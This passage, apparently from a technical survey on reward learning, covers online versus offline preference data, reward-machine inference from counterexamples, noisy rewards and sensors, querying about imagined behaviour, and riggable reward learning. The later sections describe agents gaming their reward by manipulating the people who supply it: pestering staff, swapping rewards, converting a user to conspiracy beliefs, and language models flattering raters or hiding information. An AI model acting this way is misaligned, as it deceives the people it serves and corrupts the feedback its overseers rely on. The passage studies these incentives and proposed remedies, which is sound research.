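All three alternatives did much better than offline training. The version with chosen questions needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match offline training with 200,000. This tenfold reduction reflects both fresh data and active selection. The projected thousandfold reduction at a million comparisons is an extrapolation. A large reward model with fixed preferences stood in for the raters, so the experiment tests only the effect of a changing policy. Frequent updates also eventually made performance collapse, which the researchers prevented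 by adding a small positive constant to the training signal.

Some of the benefit of fresh data is unrelated to stale reward models. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) used direct preference optimisation (DPO) and varied how often the compared responses came from an updated policy.

| Responses come from | Following instructions (AlpacaEval win rate) | Mathematics (Math500 accuracy) |
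|---|---|---|
| No training | 27.3% | 47.4% |
| The initial policy (offline) | 53.2% | 53.7% |
| A policy updated every 10 steps | 81.6% | 57.2% |
| The current policy (online) | 83.1% | 58.7% |

In the instruction runs, the same frozen reward model scored every response, so correcting the reward model can't explain the improvement over offline training. In the mathematics runs, a program checked the answers, so the reward couldn't go stale, yet fresh responses still helped. A policy evidently learns more from its own current responses than from those of an older version.

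The frozen reward model gave long answers higher scores, and responses grew longer during training, so the researchers had to adjust for length when choosing which version to keep. Training on instructions alone also reduced accuracy in mathematics from 47.4% to 35.0%.

*CroCo* (2026) provides the strongest evidence for fixed data. It compares offline and online DPO on Danish tasks with a 9-billion-parameter model, using the same reward model for both. Offline training improved the average result by about 0.6 points within 200 steps and held it there, while online training stayed within 0.2 points of the starting level. The paper attributes the difference to the reward model's biases, which online training amplifies by continually optimising against live scores. Offline training uses the reward model only once, to label the data.

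The two DPO studies are consistent if fresh responses help only when the reward model scores them accurately. A reward model may well be less reliable in Danish than in English, though *CroCo* tested only one language model in this comparison. Its online version received no fresh human labels, so the result is a reason not to optimise continuously against a frozen reward model, but it doesn't show that new human comparisons would have been useless.

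Ackermann and colleagues found that offline methods, which use fixed data, also beat online ones when there were few comparisons to learn from. But *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) describes an earlier study by Tang and colleagues in which offline training produced policies that were better at telling good responses from bad ones and worse at writing good ones. Larger models didn't close that gap.

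A developer can collect new data occasionally instead of constantly or not at all. In Lanchantin and colleagues' mathematics runs, updating the model that generated the responses only every 100 steps worked as well as updating it at every step. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) describes a less demanding option, in which the developer generates one batch from the current policy before training starts or resumes and mixes it with the existing data.

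## How contrary evidence is recognised and leads to new queries

A team can update its reward model on a fixed schedule, such as every week, or only when evidence contradicts the current hypothesis. Recognising such evidence is simple when the agent sees exact rewards, because one wrong prediction is enough to refute the hypothesis. It is harder when rewards are noisy, sensors make mistakes, or none of the hypotheses the learner can express is true.

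### Revising after every wrong prediction

JIRP, short for joint inference of reward machines and policies, assumes exact rewards. In this method, which Xu and colleagues developed before AFRAI-RL, the agent repeats a loop:

1. It acts for one episode, using its current machine to keep track of the past, and improves its policy as it goes.
2. It compares the rewards it received with those the machine outputs for the same events.
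3. If any reward differs, it stores the whole trace as a counterexample and infers a smallest machine that fits every stored trace.
4. It carries on with the new machine.

Suppose the office robot starts with a machine that never gives a reward. While exploring, it happens to take coffee to the office and receives 0, 1. The smallest machine that fits this trace has one state and gives a reward of 1 for every office visit. In the next episode, the robot goes straight to the office twice and receives 0, 0 instead of the predicted 1, 1, which rules this machine out. A passive learner with a log of flawless deliveries would have kept it. If rewards can only be 0 or 1, eight two-state machines fit both traces, and JIRP may pick any of them. They include rule A (only visits with fresh coffee earn 1) and rule B (every visit after the first coffee earns 1).

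Xu and colleagues prove that the revisions come to an end if some reward machine describes the true reward:

- No hypothesis recurs, because each new machine fits all the stored traces and each earlier machine got at least one of them wrong.
- The machines never shrink. A smaller machine that fits the traces stored now would also have fitted the shorter list before, and JIRP would have chosen it then.
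- No hypothesis has more states than the true machine, because the true machine fits every stored trace.
- With finitely many events and possible rewards, there are only finitely many machines up to that size.

For the coffee rules, the last step allows 260 machines, 4 with one state and 256 with two. For six states and four events, it allows about 8 × 10²⁵ machines of the full size alone, so the proof says nothing useful about when the revisions end. In practice, a few can be enough. In Xu and colleagues' OfficeWorld tasks, the agent reached the best policy within 150,000 steps. Episodes lasted 1,000 steps, and the agent could revise its machine only once every 30 episodes, so it made at most five revisions. (These experiments used a fast state-merging algorithm that doesn't guarantee the smallest machine, so the proof doesn't cover them.)

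L* learns more from each counterexample than JIRP does. When the teacher returned co, L* also queried coc and coo, which tested the double visit before any evidence had shown that it mattered. These additional queries are why L* needs at most 63 counterexamples for an acceptor with 64 states. JIRP makes no such queries, and instead picks a machine that fits the evidence so far and keeps it until the next wrong prediction.

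An agent could combine the two approaches by looking for traces on which the remaining candidates disagree. Two runs would be enough for the eight machines above. The run c, o, o shows where the machine goes after a delivery, and c, c, o shows what a second coffee does. These two runs and the robot's mistaken o, o form the characteristic sample for the coffee rules.

### Errors that the agent never notices

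If JIRP picks rule B when rule A is true, it corrects the mistake after a second visit that earns no reward and wastes two steps. If it picks rule A when rule B is true, the robot keeps fetching fresh coffee and receiving the reward it predicted, so it never finds a counterexample.

An agent that goes where it expects reward discovers an error only when it has predicted too much reward. So when several machines fit the data equally well, it makes sense to act first on the one that predicts the most reward, provided that testing it is safe. JIRP does not choose between machines this way.

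JIRP is still guaranteed to correct a mistaken belief in rule A eventually, but only because the agent sometimes acts at random. Every trace that can occur within an episode then has a positive probability, so any trace that exposes an error will eventually occur. But random steps lose reward, and developers often reduce them as training goes on, so the speed of that reduction matters a great deal. In the table, a random step takes one of four directions, and the agent discovers that rule B is true only if it steps straight back into the office.

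| Probability of a random step after the n-th delivery | Deliveries needed for a 90% chance of finding out |
|---|---|
| 1/10 throughout | 91 |
| 1/n | about 4,400 |
| 1/n² | never reaches 90% |

In the last row, the robot has a 64% chance of never finding out, however long it works.

Even unlimited exploration can't reveal some errors. In one of Xu and colleagues' tasks, a car must stop for exactly one time step at intersections on ordinary roads and drive straight through on priority roads. In a typical run, JIRP ended with a machine that differed from the true one but gave the same rewards on every trace the car could produce.

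Parac and colleagues describe an office that the robot can reach only after passing the coffee machine. The smallest reward machine that fits then rewards reaching the office and leaves out the coffee. It predicts rewards perfectly until somebody opens a second door that bypasses the coffee machine. The hypothesis is then out of date, although neither the reward machine nor the true reward has changed.

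### Two kinds of counterexample when rewards are noisy

If rewards vary by chance, an exact comparison keeps producing counterexamples. Two runs with the same events may earn different rewards, and then no ordinary reward machine fits both. If no two runs conflict in this way, a machine can still fit them all, but only by encoding the noise. When Corazza and colleagues gave JIRP noisy rewards, it inferred larger and larger machines until it ran out of time.

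Stochastic reward machines output a probability distribution over rewards at each transition instead of a fixed number. The learner needs a limit on how far any reward can differ from its mean, which might come from a sensor's specification. A trace is a counterexample only if at least one of its rewards differs from the predicted mean by more than this limit.

Suppose deliveries earn between 0.8 and 1.2, so a reward can differ from the mean by at most 0.2. The robot's first delivery earns 0.85, which it takes as the mean. A later delivery earns 1.15, which is 0.3 away. This is a type 1 counterexample because the robot can resolve it without changing the states or transitions, by moving its estimate to 1.0, which is within 0.2 of both rewards.

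Now suppose that the robot believes rule B and earns 0 on a second visit without fresh coffee. Under rule B, the same transition produced both this 0 and the earlier 0.85, but no single mean lies within 0.2 of both. This is a **type 2** counterexample, so the robot has to infer a new structure in which the two visits start from different machine states.

The structure settles for much the same reason as in JIRP, since no structure recurs. The estimates never quite settle, because sooner or later a more extreme reward shifts one of them slightly. These repeated corrections bring the estimated means to the right values.

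If the limit is too low, the learner again mistakes noise for structure, and if it is too high, the learner misses real structure. With rewards of 0 and 1 and a limit of 0.5, for example, no reward can contradict a one-state machine that predicts 0.5 for every office visit. Corazza and colleagues' convergence proof therefore assumes that the noise never completely covers the difference between two rewards with different means. The coffee machine that makes weak coffee 10% of the time breaks this assumption, because a delivery earns either 0 or 1 and an empty-handed visit always earns 0, which falls within the same range. To tell the two apart, a learner has to count how often each reward occurs, as in the version of L* by Velasquez and colleagues.

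Corazza and colleagues compared their method with JIRP and with a simpler remedy, in which the agent repeats each counterexample several times and averages the rewards. In a mining task where ore prices fluctuate, their method learned fastest, even though the averaging agent could replay every counterexample 20 times. In a farming task, the averaging agent needed only five repetitions but got stuck because the same run rarely occurred twice. JIRP timed out on both tasks, but all three methods did equally well without noise.

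### When the agent misreads events

Noise can also affect the events. In Parac and colleagues' example, a coffee detector is right 99% of the time, but only two of the 108 squares have coffee. When the detector fires, the probability that the agent is on one of them is therefore only 65%. In an episode of 500 steps, the detector has a more than 99% chance of making at least one mistake. A learner that treated every mismatch as a counterexample would keep revising its machine to explain detector errors.

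Prob-IRM, a method that Parac and colleagues introduced in 2024 and extended in an October 2026 article, keeps a probability for each state of the reward machine. After one signal from the coffee detector, the agent assigns a probability of 65% to "has coffee" and almost all the rest to "no coffee". It updates these probabilities at every step.

The method assumes that the agent knows for certain whether each episode ended in success, irrecoverable failure or neither. If the agent's beliefs gave the actual ending a probability of p, the prediction error is −ln p, which is about 0.1 when p is 90% and 2.3 when p is 10%. The agent averages the errors since it last learned a machine and learns a new one when the average exceeds a threshold. The default threshold is 0.6, which is the average error if the agent gives every actual ending a probability of about 55%. Because the agent averages its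 errors, a single odd episode seldom makes it learn a new machine, but a run of moderately bad predictions does.

Two further rules prevent hasty revisions. The agent must complete a minimum number of episodes after each relearning, and it keeps the old machine unless the new one has a better score, based on the machine's size and how well it fits the stored traces.

Parac and colleagues compared Prob-IRM with ISA, a related method that treats every mismatch as a counterexample. With perfect sensors, both solved all three OfficeWorld tasks. When one sensor was wrong 10% or 20% of the time, ISA performed much worse, and on the hardest task (visiting four places in order) it no longer converged. Prob-IRM solved that task at 10% and had trouble at 20%, mainly in one set of runs. The two methods also differ in how they fit machines to traces, so the difference in performance can't be attributed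 to the relearning rule alone.

Prob-IRM can also go wrong because it treats repeated signals as independent evidence. An agent that keeps bumping into the wall beside the coffee machine becomes more certain each time that it has coffee, although it has learned nothing new. After three signals from the same square, its belief has risen from 65% to 96%.

The traces also become less varied as the agent improves, because it repeats its best route. To keep what the old machine got right, Prob-IRM adds examples generated from that machine and gives them a quarter of the weight of observed traces. This made learning much faster in a task with four balls to touch in order and sensors that were wrong 20% of the time. But the generated examples also repeat any mistake in the old machine, which makes the mistake harder to correct.

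Finally, JIRP's termination proof no longer applies, because a new machine may ignore some of the stored traces. Parac and colleagues give the example of a corridor with A at one end and B at the other, where reaching either completes the task. Each transition in a machine adds a penalty of 6, and ignoring traces adds up to 10, in proportion to the share ignored. The correct machine needs two transitions, for a penalty of 12. A machine that recognises only the more common destination needs one transition and ignores at most half the traces, so its penalty is at most 6 + 5 = 11 and the learner always chooses it. If the more common destination keeps alternating between A and B, the learner switches between two wrong machines forever. This is unlikely to matter much in practice, because each switch tends to need more new traces than the last, and the hundredth takes about 500 million.

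### When every hypothesis is wrong

Both JIRP's proof and Corazza and colleagues' version of it assume that the learner can express the true reward. Suppose an office visit earns 1 whenever coffees outnumber office visits so far. No reward machine can represent this rule for episodes of any length. A machine can fit episodes of limited length, but it needs more states as the episodes get longer. JIRP will keep finding counterexamples and adding states. If the machine keeps growing, something other than its structure may therefore be wrong.

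The machine's growth doesn't show what is wrong, since noise also makes it grow. A change in what people want can cause a worse problem, because old and new traces can contradict each other. If the staff switch to tea, the trace c, o, which earned 0, 1 last month, now earns 0, 0. JIRP never discards a stored trace, so no machine of any size fits both results, and an exact search would never end.

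The agent can investigate a conflicting trace by repeating it. If the trace consistently earns the new reward, the rule has probably changed, and the agent should drop the old traces. If the reward varies between runs, the cause may be chance, or an event that the labelling function leaves out, such as someone being in the office. In that case, the agent needs to ask a person what it is missing.

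Learners that weigh hypotheses by probability can fail less visibly. Suppose a person can guide a robot arm along any of 100 paths, and the path they choose had a probability of 1/1,000 under the robot's first hypothesis and 1/10,000 under its second. If the robot considered the two hypotheses equally likely before, it now gives the first a probability of 91%. A second demonstration with the same probabilities raises this to 99%. Yet both hypotheses gave the person's choices a lower probability than random guessing would have, which is 1/100 for each path. The robot becomes confident in the first hypothesis because it only compares the two with each other, which doesn't show that either is right.

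To detect this, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, let the robot also infer how reliably the person seems to follow each hypothesis. A hypothesis θ assigns a cost C_θ to each path x, and the person chooses x with a probability proportional to e^(−ηC_θ(x)). η measures reliability, as in inverse reinforcement learning, but the robot infers it instead of assuming a fixed value. If the person appears close to random (η near 0) under every hypothesis, they probably care about something the robot doesn't know about. In the example above, a robot that also considered random choice, with the same initial weight as each hypothesis, would be 90% sure that the person was choosing randomly after one demonstration and 99% sure after two.

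Bobu and colleagues propose that a robot working alongside a person should stop and ask what the person means when the most likely η is below a threshold for every hypothesis. A robot that receives occasional corrections during a task could ignore such a correction and continue.

In a test of the idea, 12 people guided a robot arm carrying a coffee cup from a shelf to a table. The robot could represent three concerns: moving efficiently, staying close to the table and keeping away from a laptop.

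| What people tried to do | What the robot inferred |
|---|---|
| Avoid the laptop | The right concern with high reliability, from 10 of the 12 demonstrations |
| Keep the cup away from their own body, which the robot could not represent | Low reliability under every hypothesis |
| The same, from a different starting point | From some demonstrations, high reliability for avoiding the laptop |
| Stay close to the table | No clear answer from one demonstration; the right concern from all 12 |

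The third row shows a missed error. Some of the paths that avoided the person's body also happened to avoid the laptop, so a wrong hypothesis explained them well. The fourth row is nearly a false alarm. The robot's formula favoured lowering the cup at once, but people lowered it gradually, so their demonstrations looked unreliable even though the robot already accounted for the table. More demonstrations helped in both cases, though the laptop hypothesis remained slightly ahead in the third row.

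When a person pushes the arm to correct it, the robot has to assess each push immediately. Bobu and colleagues estimate η by comparing the push with the weakest one that would have changed the known features by the same amount. Suppose the only known feature is the distance to the table. A downward push changes this distance efficiently, so the robot learns from it. A twist that turns the cup upright may also move the cup slightly towards the table, but very inefficiently, so the robot infers that the person probably meant something else and hardly changes its weights.

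In a study with 12 users, this method led to significantly smaller errors than a fixed η when people corrected something the robot couldn't represent, and made no significant difference when they corrected something it could. Users noticed less unintended learning, but they did not feel that the robot understood them significantly better or was more successful at the task. This makes sense because the method limits unintended learning but doesn't teach the robot what it was missing. The users had instructions about what to teach, and each task involved only a few features. Bobu and colleagues expect detection to be harder with richer hypothesis spaces, where some hypothesis can explain almost any single input. The robot then needs a varied set of inputs that no single hypothesis can explain, and the researchers leave open how it should ask for them.

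### Waiting for evidence or keeping to a schedule

A robot that wrongly believes rule A won't find its error by waiting for a counterexample, because none arrives, or by relearning every week from its own deliveries, because the new traces look like the old ones. Relearning on a schedule helps only if it brings in evidence that the agent's usual behaviour wouldn't produce.

False alarms are mainly a problem for learners that revise after every mismatch. Revising on a schedule limits how often they can happen but leaves real errors in place for longer. Xu and colleagues' experiments combined the two approaches. The agent collected counterexamples and, every 30 or 100 episodes, learned a new machine if it had at least one. This preserves the convergence guarantee as long as the agent still infers smallest machines. With a 30-episode interval, the agent keeps using a failed machine for an average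 of about 15 more episodes, or about 15,000 steps in OfficeWorld.

Batches can also make the search for a new machine harder. Parac and colleagues gave ISA all the conflicting traces from each round of training at once, and its search then timed out on the task with four balls, even with perfect sensors.

Their test of Prob-IRM's threshold comes closest to comparing the two approaches directly. They varied the threshold from 0, which triggers relearning in every round and so amounts to a schedule, to 2, which delays relearning until the agent gives the actual ending a probability of less than about 13.5%. Performance hardly changed. They attribute this to the rule that a new machine must score better than the old one, which makes unnecessary relearning harmless.

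Relearning in every round may still be slow. The test used a task of fetching coffee and mail, in which relearning at the default threshold always took less than 1% of the running time. On the task of visiting four places with sensors that were wrong 20% of the time, relearning took 27% of the running time on average and 75% in the worst run, so relearning in every round could easily take longer than the rest of the training.

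A reward model for a language model supplies the reward itself during training, so nothing contradicts it until people label new responses. Somebody therefore has to schedule at least some of that labelling instead of waiting for a counterexample, though retraining can still depend on the result. In Meta's chat product, the reward model's agreement with raters fell from 61% to 50%. About 190 new comparisons would detect such a drop nine times out of ten, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if agreement had not changed. Testing a model retrained on newer data would then show whether the drop occurred simply because the new conversations were harder to judge.

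## When asking does harm or changes the answer

The office robot wastes only two steps when it tests a second visit without fresh coffee, but other questions can do more harm. If a robot can find out whether people mind a broken vase only by breaking one, it does the harm before it gets the answer. An agent that collects answers while it maximises reward may also find it easier to change the answers than to earn the reward. A learner with a fixed log largely avoids both problems, because it takes no actions and the answers were recorded before it began learning.

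### Asking about imagined behaviour

An agent that learns only from its own experience has to encounter a danger before it can learn to avoid it. In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (2022), Rahtz, Varma and colleagues trained a standard agent to collect apples on a platform without walls. Even in the best case, it fell off the edge more than 900 times before it learned not to.

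A person can judge a fall without anybody falling. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, use this in a method called ReQueST:

1. Train a simulator on recorded behaviour.
2. Use the simulator to make up runs, and ask a person to label each step as good, neutral or unsafe.
3. Train several reward models on the labels, make up new runs with their help, and repeat until the person is satisfied.
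4. Let the agent act in the real environment, where it plans with the simulator and the learned reward.

ReQueST looks for four kinds of run. In some, the reward models disagree as much as possible. Others have the highest predicted reward, so that the person can catch behaviour the models overrate, or the lowest, because ordinary behaviour contains few examples of danger. The rest differ as much as possible from earlier queries. In each case, the program searches for the run τ that maximises

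J(τ) + λ log p(τ),

where J measures how well the run serves the purpose and p is its probability according to the simulator. With a small λ, the person may see runs that could never happen.

In one test, the agent started from one corner of a square during training, then had to reach its goal from the opposite corner, close to a trap. The demonstrations never went near the trap, so a reward model trained on them alone would have missed it. Two methods whose queries covered only real behaviour in the training environment also missed it, and their agents failed 75% of the time. ReQueST's reward model recognised every unsafe state, and its agent never entered the trap.

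The test conditions favoured ReQueST. Reddy and colleagues set λ to 0, so a query could place the agent directly in the trap. They wrote the simulator for this task by hand, and a program with access to the true reward gave the labels. When the agent started from the same corner in training and testing, ReQueST did no better than the other methods. It did outperform them in a car racing game with the same conditions in training and testing, largely because the other methods' training data seldom included the car leaving the road. Realistic queries worked best in that game, and Reddy and colleagues note that unrealistic ones can be hard for a person to interpret.

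### What simulation errors do

Rahtz and colleagues tried ReQueST with real people. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring the platform while trying not to fall off, which provided the data for the simulator. Contractors spent another 10 hours watching simulated clips and drawing a curve to show how well the agent was doing at each moment. The resulting agent ate two of the three apples on average, compared with one for random movement and three for the standard agent. The only falls during its training were contractors' mistakes, and the standard agent's training involved 3 to 20 times as many falls. Repeating the whole procedure without the runs that included falls made no significant difference to the final agent's safety, so the simulator didn't need examples of falls.

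The simulator was imperfect, however. Apples shimmered in and out of existence, and long runs sometimes dissolved into a jumble of colours. These errors did damage in three places:

- **The answers.** Contractors couldn't judge distances consistently in blurred clips. Their instructions were to draw 0 if they couldn't tell what was happening.
- **The reward model.** Its predictions rose and fell as apples flickered.
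- **The plans.** The agent used the same simulator to choose its actions.

The simulator was also too inaccurate to show whether the finished agent was safe. Rahtz and colleagues chose the reward model's settings by running agents in the "real" environment, a video game. They acknowledge that this wouldn't be possible in a real application. More data helped only up to a point, and they expected better image generation to help further.

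Errors in a simulator's dynamics are harder to see than blur. If the simulator wrongly shows a vase surviving a fall, the person will correctly label the intact vase as fine, and the agent will go on to drop a real one. No number of labels for that clip would expose the mistake, because the labels only give information about the reward.

ReQueST also works best when there are signs of danger before any harm occurs. Contractors could mark the area near the edge as unsafe, but a robot holding a porcelain cup over a stone floor goes from safe to unsafe the moment it opens its gripper. Rahtz and colleagues suggest practising with plastic cups, in the hope that the simulator generalises to porcelain ones.

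A robot can sometimes find the answer in its surroundings instead of asking. In *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World*, Shah has a robot infer preferences from the state in which people have left a place. An intact vase in a busy corridor, for example, suggests that people have taken care to walk around it. This evidence is most useful for learning what the robot should leave alone. Used by itself, it biases the robot too strongly toward keeping things as they are.

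### Riggable and influenceable learning

In another of Rahtz and colleagues' environments, the distance between two red blocks determined the reward that the standard agent observed. The agent pushed the blocks apart, received a high reward until the end of the episode and largely ignored the apples. An agent that gets its reward from people's answers could similarly influence those people to give answers that increase its reward.

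*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who asks one parent which career to pursue. The parent's answer determines whether the child pursues the banker reward, which is easy to earn and gives 10, or the doctor reward, which gives 1.

In general, a learning process assigns a probability P(R | h) to each reward R after each complete history h of actions and observations. Armstrong and colleagues define two properties:

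- The process is **uninfluenceable** if the environment μ alone determines how probable each reward is, and the agent merely finds out about μ. Formally, P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | h), where the sum runs over the possible environments.
- The process is **unriggable** if the average reward function the agent expects to end up with, Σ P(h | π) Σ P(R | h) R, is the same for every policy π. This must also hold from any point partway through a history.

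Which properties hold depends on what the child believes about the parents.

| The child's belief | Influenceable? | Riggable? |
|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, with even odds on either career | No | No |
| Each parent's answer is an independent coin toss | Yes | No |
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | Yes | Yes |

In the last row, the child picks a career by choosing which parent to ask. In the middle row, that choice doesn't change the odds of each career, but no fact about the world determines which career is right. Suppose the mother would say banker and the father would say doctor. Then the right career is banker if the child asks her and doctor if the child asks him.

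An uninfluenceable process is always unriggable, because the agent's beliefs about the reward come entirely from its beliefs about the environment. Whatever the agent does, its later beliefs about the environment, averaged over everything it might observe, equal its present ones. The converse holds only in a weaker sense. If the set of possible environments is large enough, every unriggable process has the same expected rewards, and so the same best policies, as some uninfluenceable process.

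That equivalent process may not be one anybody wanted. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is supposed to win. Before the toss, it can swap the two rewards, so that it earns 1 if its opponent wins. The chance of ending up with a reward for white winning is ½ whether or not the agent swaps, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent swaps the rewards.

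### Choosing what is worse under every reward

Riggable learning can lead to stranger choices. Suppose the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor", and asking the mother lowers the total by 1 under either reward function.

| | Banker reward | Doctor reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 |
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 |

Asking the father gives a higher total under both the banker reward and the doctor reward. But the choice of parent also determines which reward counts. Asking the mother selects the banker reward, for a total of 9, while asking the father selects the doctor reward, for a total of 1, so the child asks the mother.

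Armstrong and colleagues prove that the best policy for an unriggable process never makes this kind of sacrifice. A riggable process doesn't always lead to one, but its rewards can always be replaced with others that do, leaving the rest of the process unchanged.

The experimenters also put the example on a small grid with money to the north, a stethoscope to the south, the father one square to the west and the mother two squares to the east. Each step carries a penalty of 0.1. If the agent asks nobody, it gives each reward a weight of one half. The experimenters stipulated that the mother's answer is correct.

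| Parents' answers | What the ordinary learner does | Its true reward | Counterfactual learner's true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor (known) | Walks to the mother for an answer it can already predict, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both doctor (known) | Avoids asking and takes the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent coin tosses | Asks the father, who is closer | 2.45 on average | 5.0 on average |
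| Agreement, with even odds | Asks the father | 5.2 on average | 5.2 on average |

In the second row, the ordinary learner predicts with certainty that either parent would say doctor. If it doesn't ask, it keeps half its weight on the banker reward and scores taking the money at 4.9.

The learner in the last column uses Armstrong and colleagues' remedy. Its reward is the one it *would have* learned by following a fixed default policy, here walking straight to the mother. In place of P(R | h), it uses

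P(R | μ) = Σ P(h | π₀, μ) P(R | h),

where π₀ is the default policy and the sum runs over the histories it could produce. The agent's real actions don't appear in the formula, so they can reveal the reward but can't change it. Armstrong and colleagues compare this to an instruction to maximise whatever somebody would have written in an envelope if the agent had never been switched on. The agent can still write its own note, but the note reveals nothing about what the other one would have been.

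The remedy requires the agent to work out what would have happened, and its designers to define in advance what counts as asking and who counts as a parent. The choice of default also matters. If the default had been to walk to the father, his answer would have been the correct one. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a process people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable, so protecting the process from the agent's influence reduces people's ability to correct it later.

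### If the reward is a fixed fact

The child's problem arises because the parent's answer creates the reward. The coffee rules are different, because rule A (only visits with fresh coffee earn 1) or rule B (every visit after the first coffee earns 1) is true whatever anyone says. For any question q with possible answers y, a learner that updates correctly satisfies

Σ P(y | q) P(A | y, q) = P(A).

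It can expect to become more certain, but not to move towards rule B on average.

Suppose the robot has just delivered a coffee and considers rules A and B equally likely. In the next 20 steps, it can fetch and deliver another coffee, which earns 1 under either rule, or walk in and out of the office, which earns 10 under rule B and 0 under rule A. It can also ask a member of staff which rule applies and get a truthful answer, or pester them until they say "rule B" to get rid of it.

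| What the robot expects to earn | Plain question | Pestering |
|---|---|---|
| If it treats the answer as the rule | 5.5 | 10 |
| If it treats the answer as evidence | 5.5 | 5 |

A robot that treats the answer as evidence knows that pestering produces "rule B" whichever rule is true, so it learns nothing from pestering and prefers the plain question. The other robot also predicts that pestering will produce "rule B" either way, but it then takes that answer as proof of rule B. It expects 10 only because these beliefs are inconsistent.

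Rigging doesn't arise if the reward is a fixed unknown fact *and* the agent allows for its own effect on the answers. A reader of *learning and manipulating learning*, a post introducing Armstrong and colleagues' paper, objected similarly that manipulating a teacher is more a problem of reasoning than of machine learning. But practical systems can easily have the inconsistency built in. Language models are usually trained with a reward model that is fitted to raters' choices as if they simply reported what the raters want, while the policy is trained to do whatever earns a high score. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) warn in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that such training can teach a model to win raters over by flattering them, sounding authoritative or hiding information.

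In an assistance game, a person and an assistant act in the same environment and share one reward, but only the person knows what it is. Shah points out that learning needs no separate objective in this model, because the assistant learns whenever doing so helps it earn the unknown reward. The assistant can't change that reward by pestering the person. *AssistanceZero* (2025) therefore argues that assistance games remove incentives for deception.

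This argument applies to an assistant that solves the game correctly with a good model of the person. A neural network trained on the game might not reason this way in new situations. The person may also still be learning what they like. In the simulations in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019), assistants that allowed for this usually helped, but assistants that assumed the person already knew their preferences could do worse than no assistant.

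Assistance games are becoming more practical to solve. Earlier experiments had about ten possible rewards or fewer, while *AssistanceZero* works with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first provably efficient learning algorithms for assistance games that repeat over many rounds. The person's preferences may differ from round to round, and the algorithms aim to do nearly as well as the best pair of strategies chosen in hindsight. The paper also proves fundamental limits on learning in the "adaptive" setting, which in this kind of theory usually means that later rounds can depend on what the learner did earlier.

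### When people's preferences change

If the agent's actions can change what people want, the reward is no longer fixed. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories. At first, Bob values each exposure at −100. After the first one, he becomes a believer and values each at +100. Ten exposures are worth −100 + 9 × 100 = 800 if each is scored by the preferences Bob holds at the time, but −1,000 if all are scored by his original preferences. If doing nothing earns 0, a system that maximises the first total will convert Bob whenever it has at least three steps.

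Bob never gives a false answer, and the system may know exactly what he wants at every step, so better inference doesn't help. Treating Bob's preferences as part of the environment's state doesn't help either, because somebody still has to decide which of them should count. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues' game scores each round by the preferences held in that round. If the assistant's actions could change Bob's preferences, that scoring would reward converting him.

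Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find a fault in each:

| What judges the agent's actions | Main fault |
|---|---|
| Preferences at the time | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| Final preferences | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Initial preferences | Can hold people to views they would have outgrown |
| Preferences people would have had if the agent did nothing | Gives up on helping people improve their preferences, and can still influence them badly |
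| Preferences at the time, but the agent may not alter how they develop | Often allows little besides inaction |
| Preferences at the time, looking only one step ahead | Makes the agent less capable, and still rewards some influence, such as clickbait |
| One set of preferences chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| All possible preferences, none of which may rank the result below inaction | Can rule out everything except inaction |

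The fourth row closely resembles the counterfactual remedy, with inaction as the default policy. Carroll and colleagues show how it can fail using the example of Derek, who longs to be a poet but would never become one without encouragement. If left alone, he would keep longing to be one, so an assistant following this objective would turn him into a poet. He would then hate his new life, valuing each step of it at −10.

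They conclude that there may be no straightforward solution, but they are cautiously optimistic because people manage to help each other acceptably without having solved the problem.

### What fixed data do not escape

Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot whose reward model is trained once and then frozen, as in the third row of the table. It learns what its user Charlie wants while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, and it may go on encouraging them when he would otherwise have begun to question them. Collecting new data might not help, because if the chatbot has kept Charlie in the same frame of mind, he may repeat his old answers. Logged data can also contain influence from before the learner existed. If raters preferred flattering responses from an earlier model, any reward model trained on their choices learns that preference.

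The collector of a fixed data set also chooses what to record. If the collector asks only the mother, that choice settles the child's career, just as it was settled when the child chose which parent to ask. The learner can't have made this choice to simplify its own task, but the collector may have had other reasons for it, and those may not be recorded in the data.

The instructions given to the people who answer also affect their answers. Rahtz and colleagues told their contractors that avoiding the edge was more important than eating apples, so a clip that showed the agent close to both should get the lowest score. The reward model therefore learned the researchers' priority from the contractors' curves.
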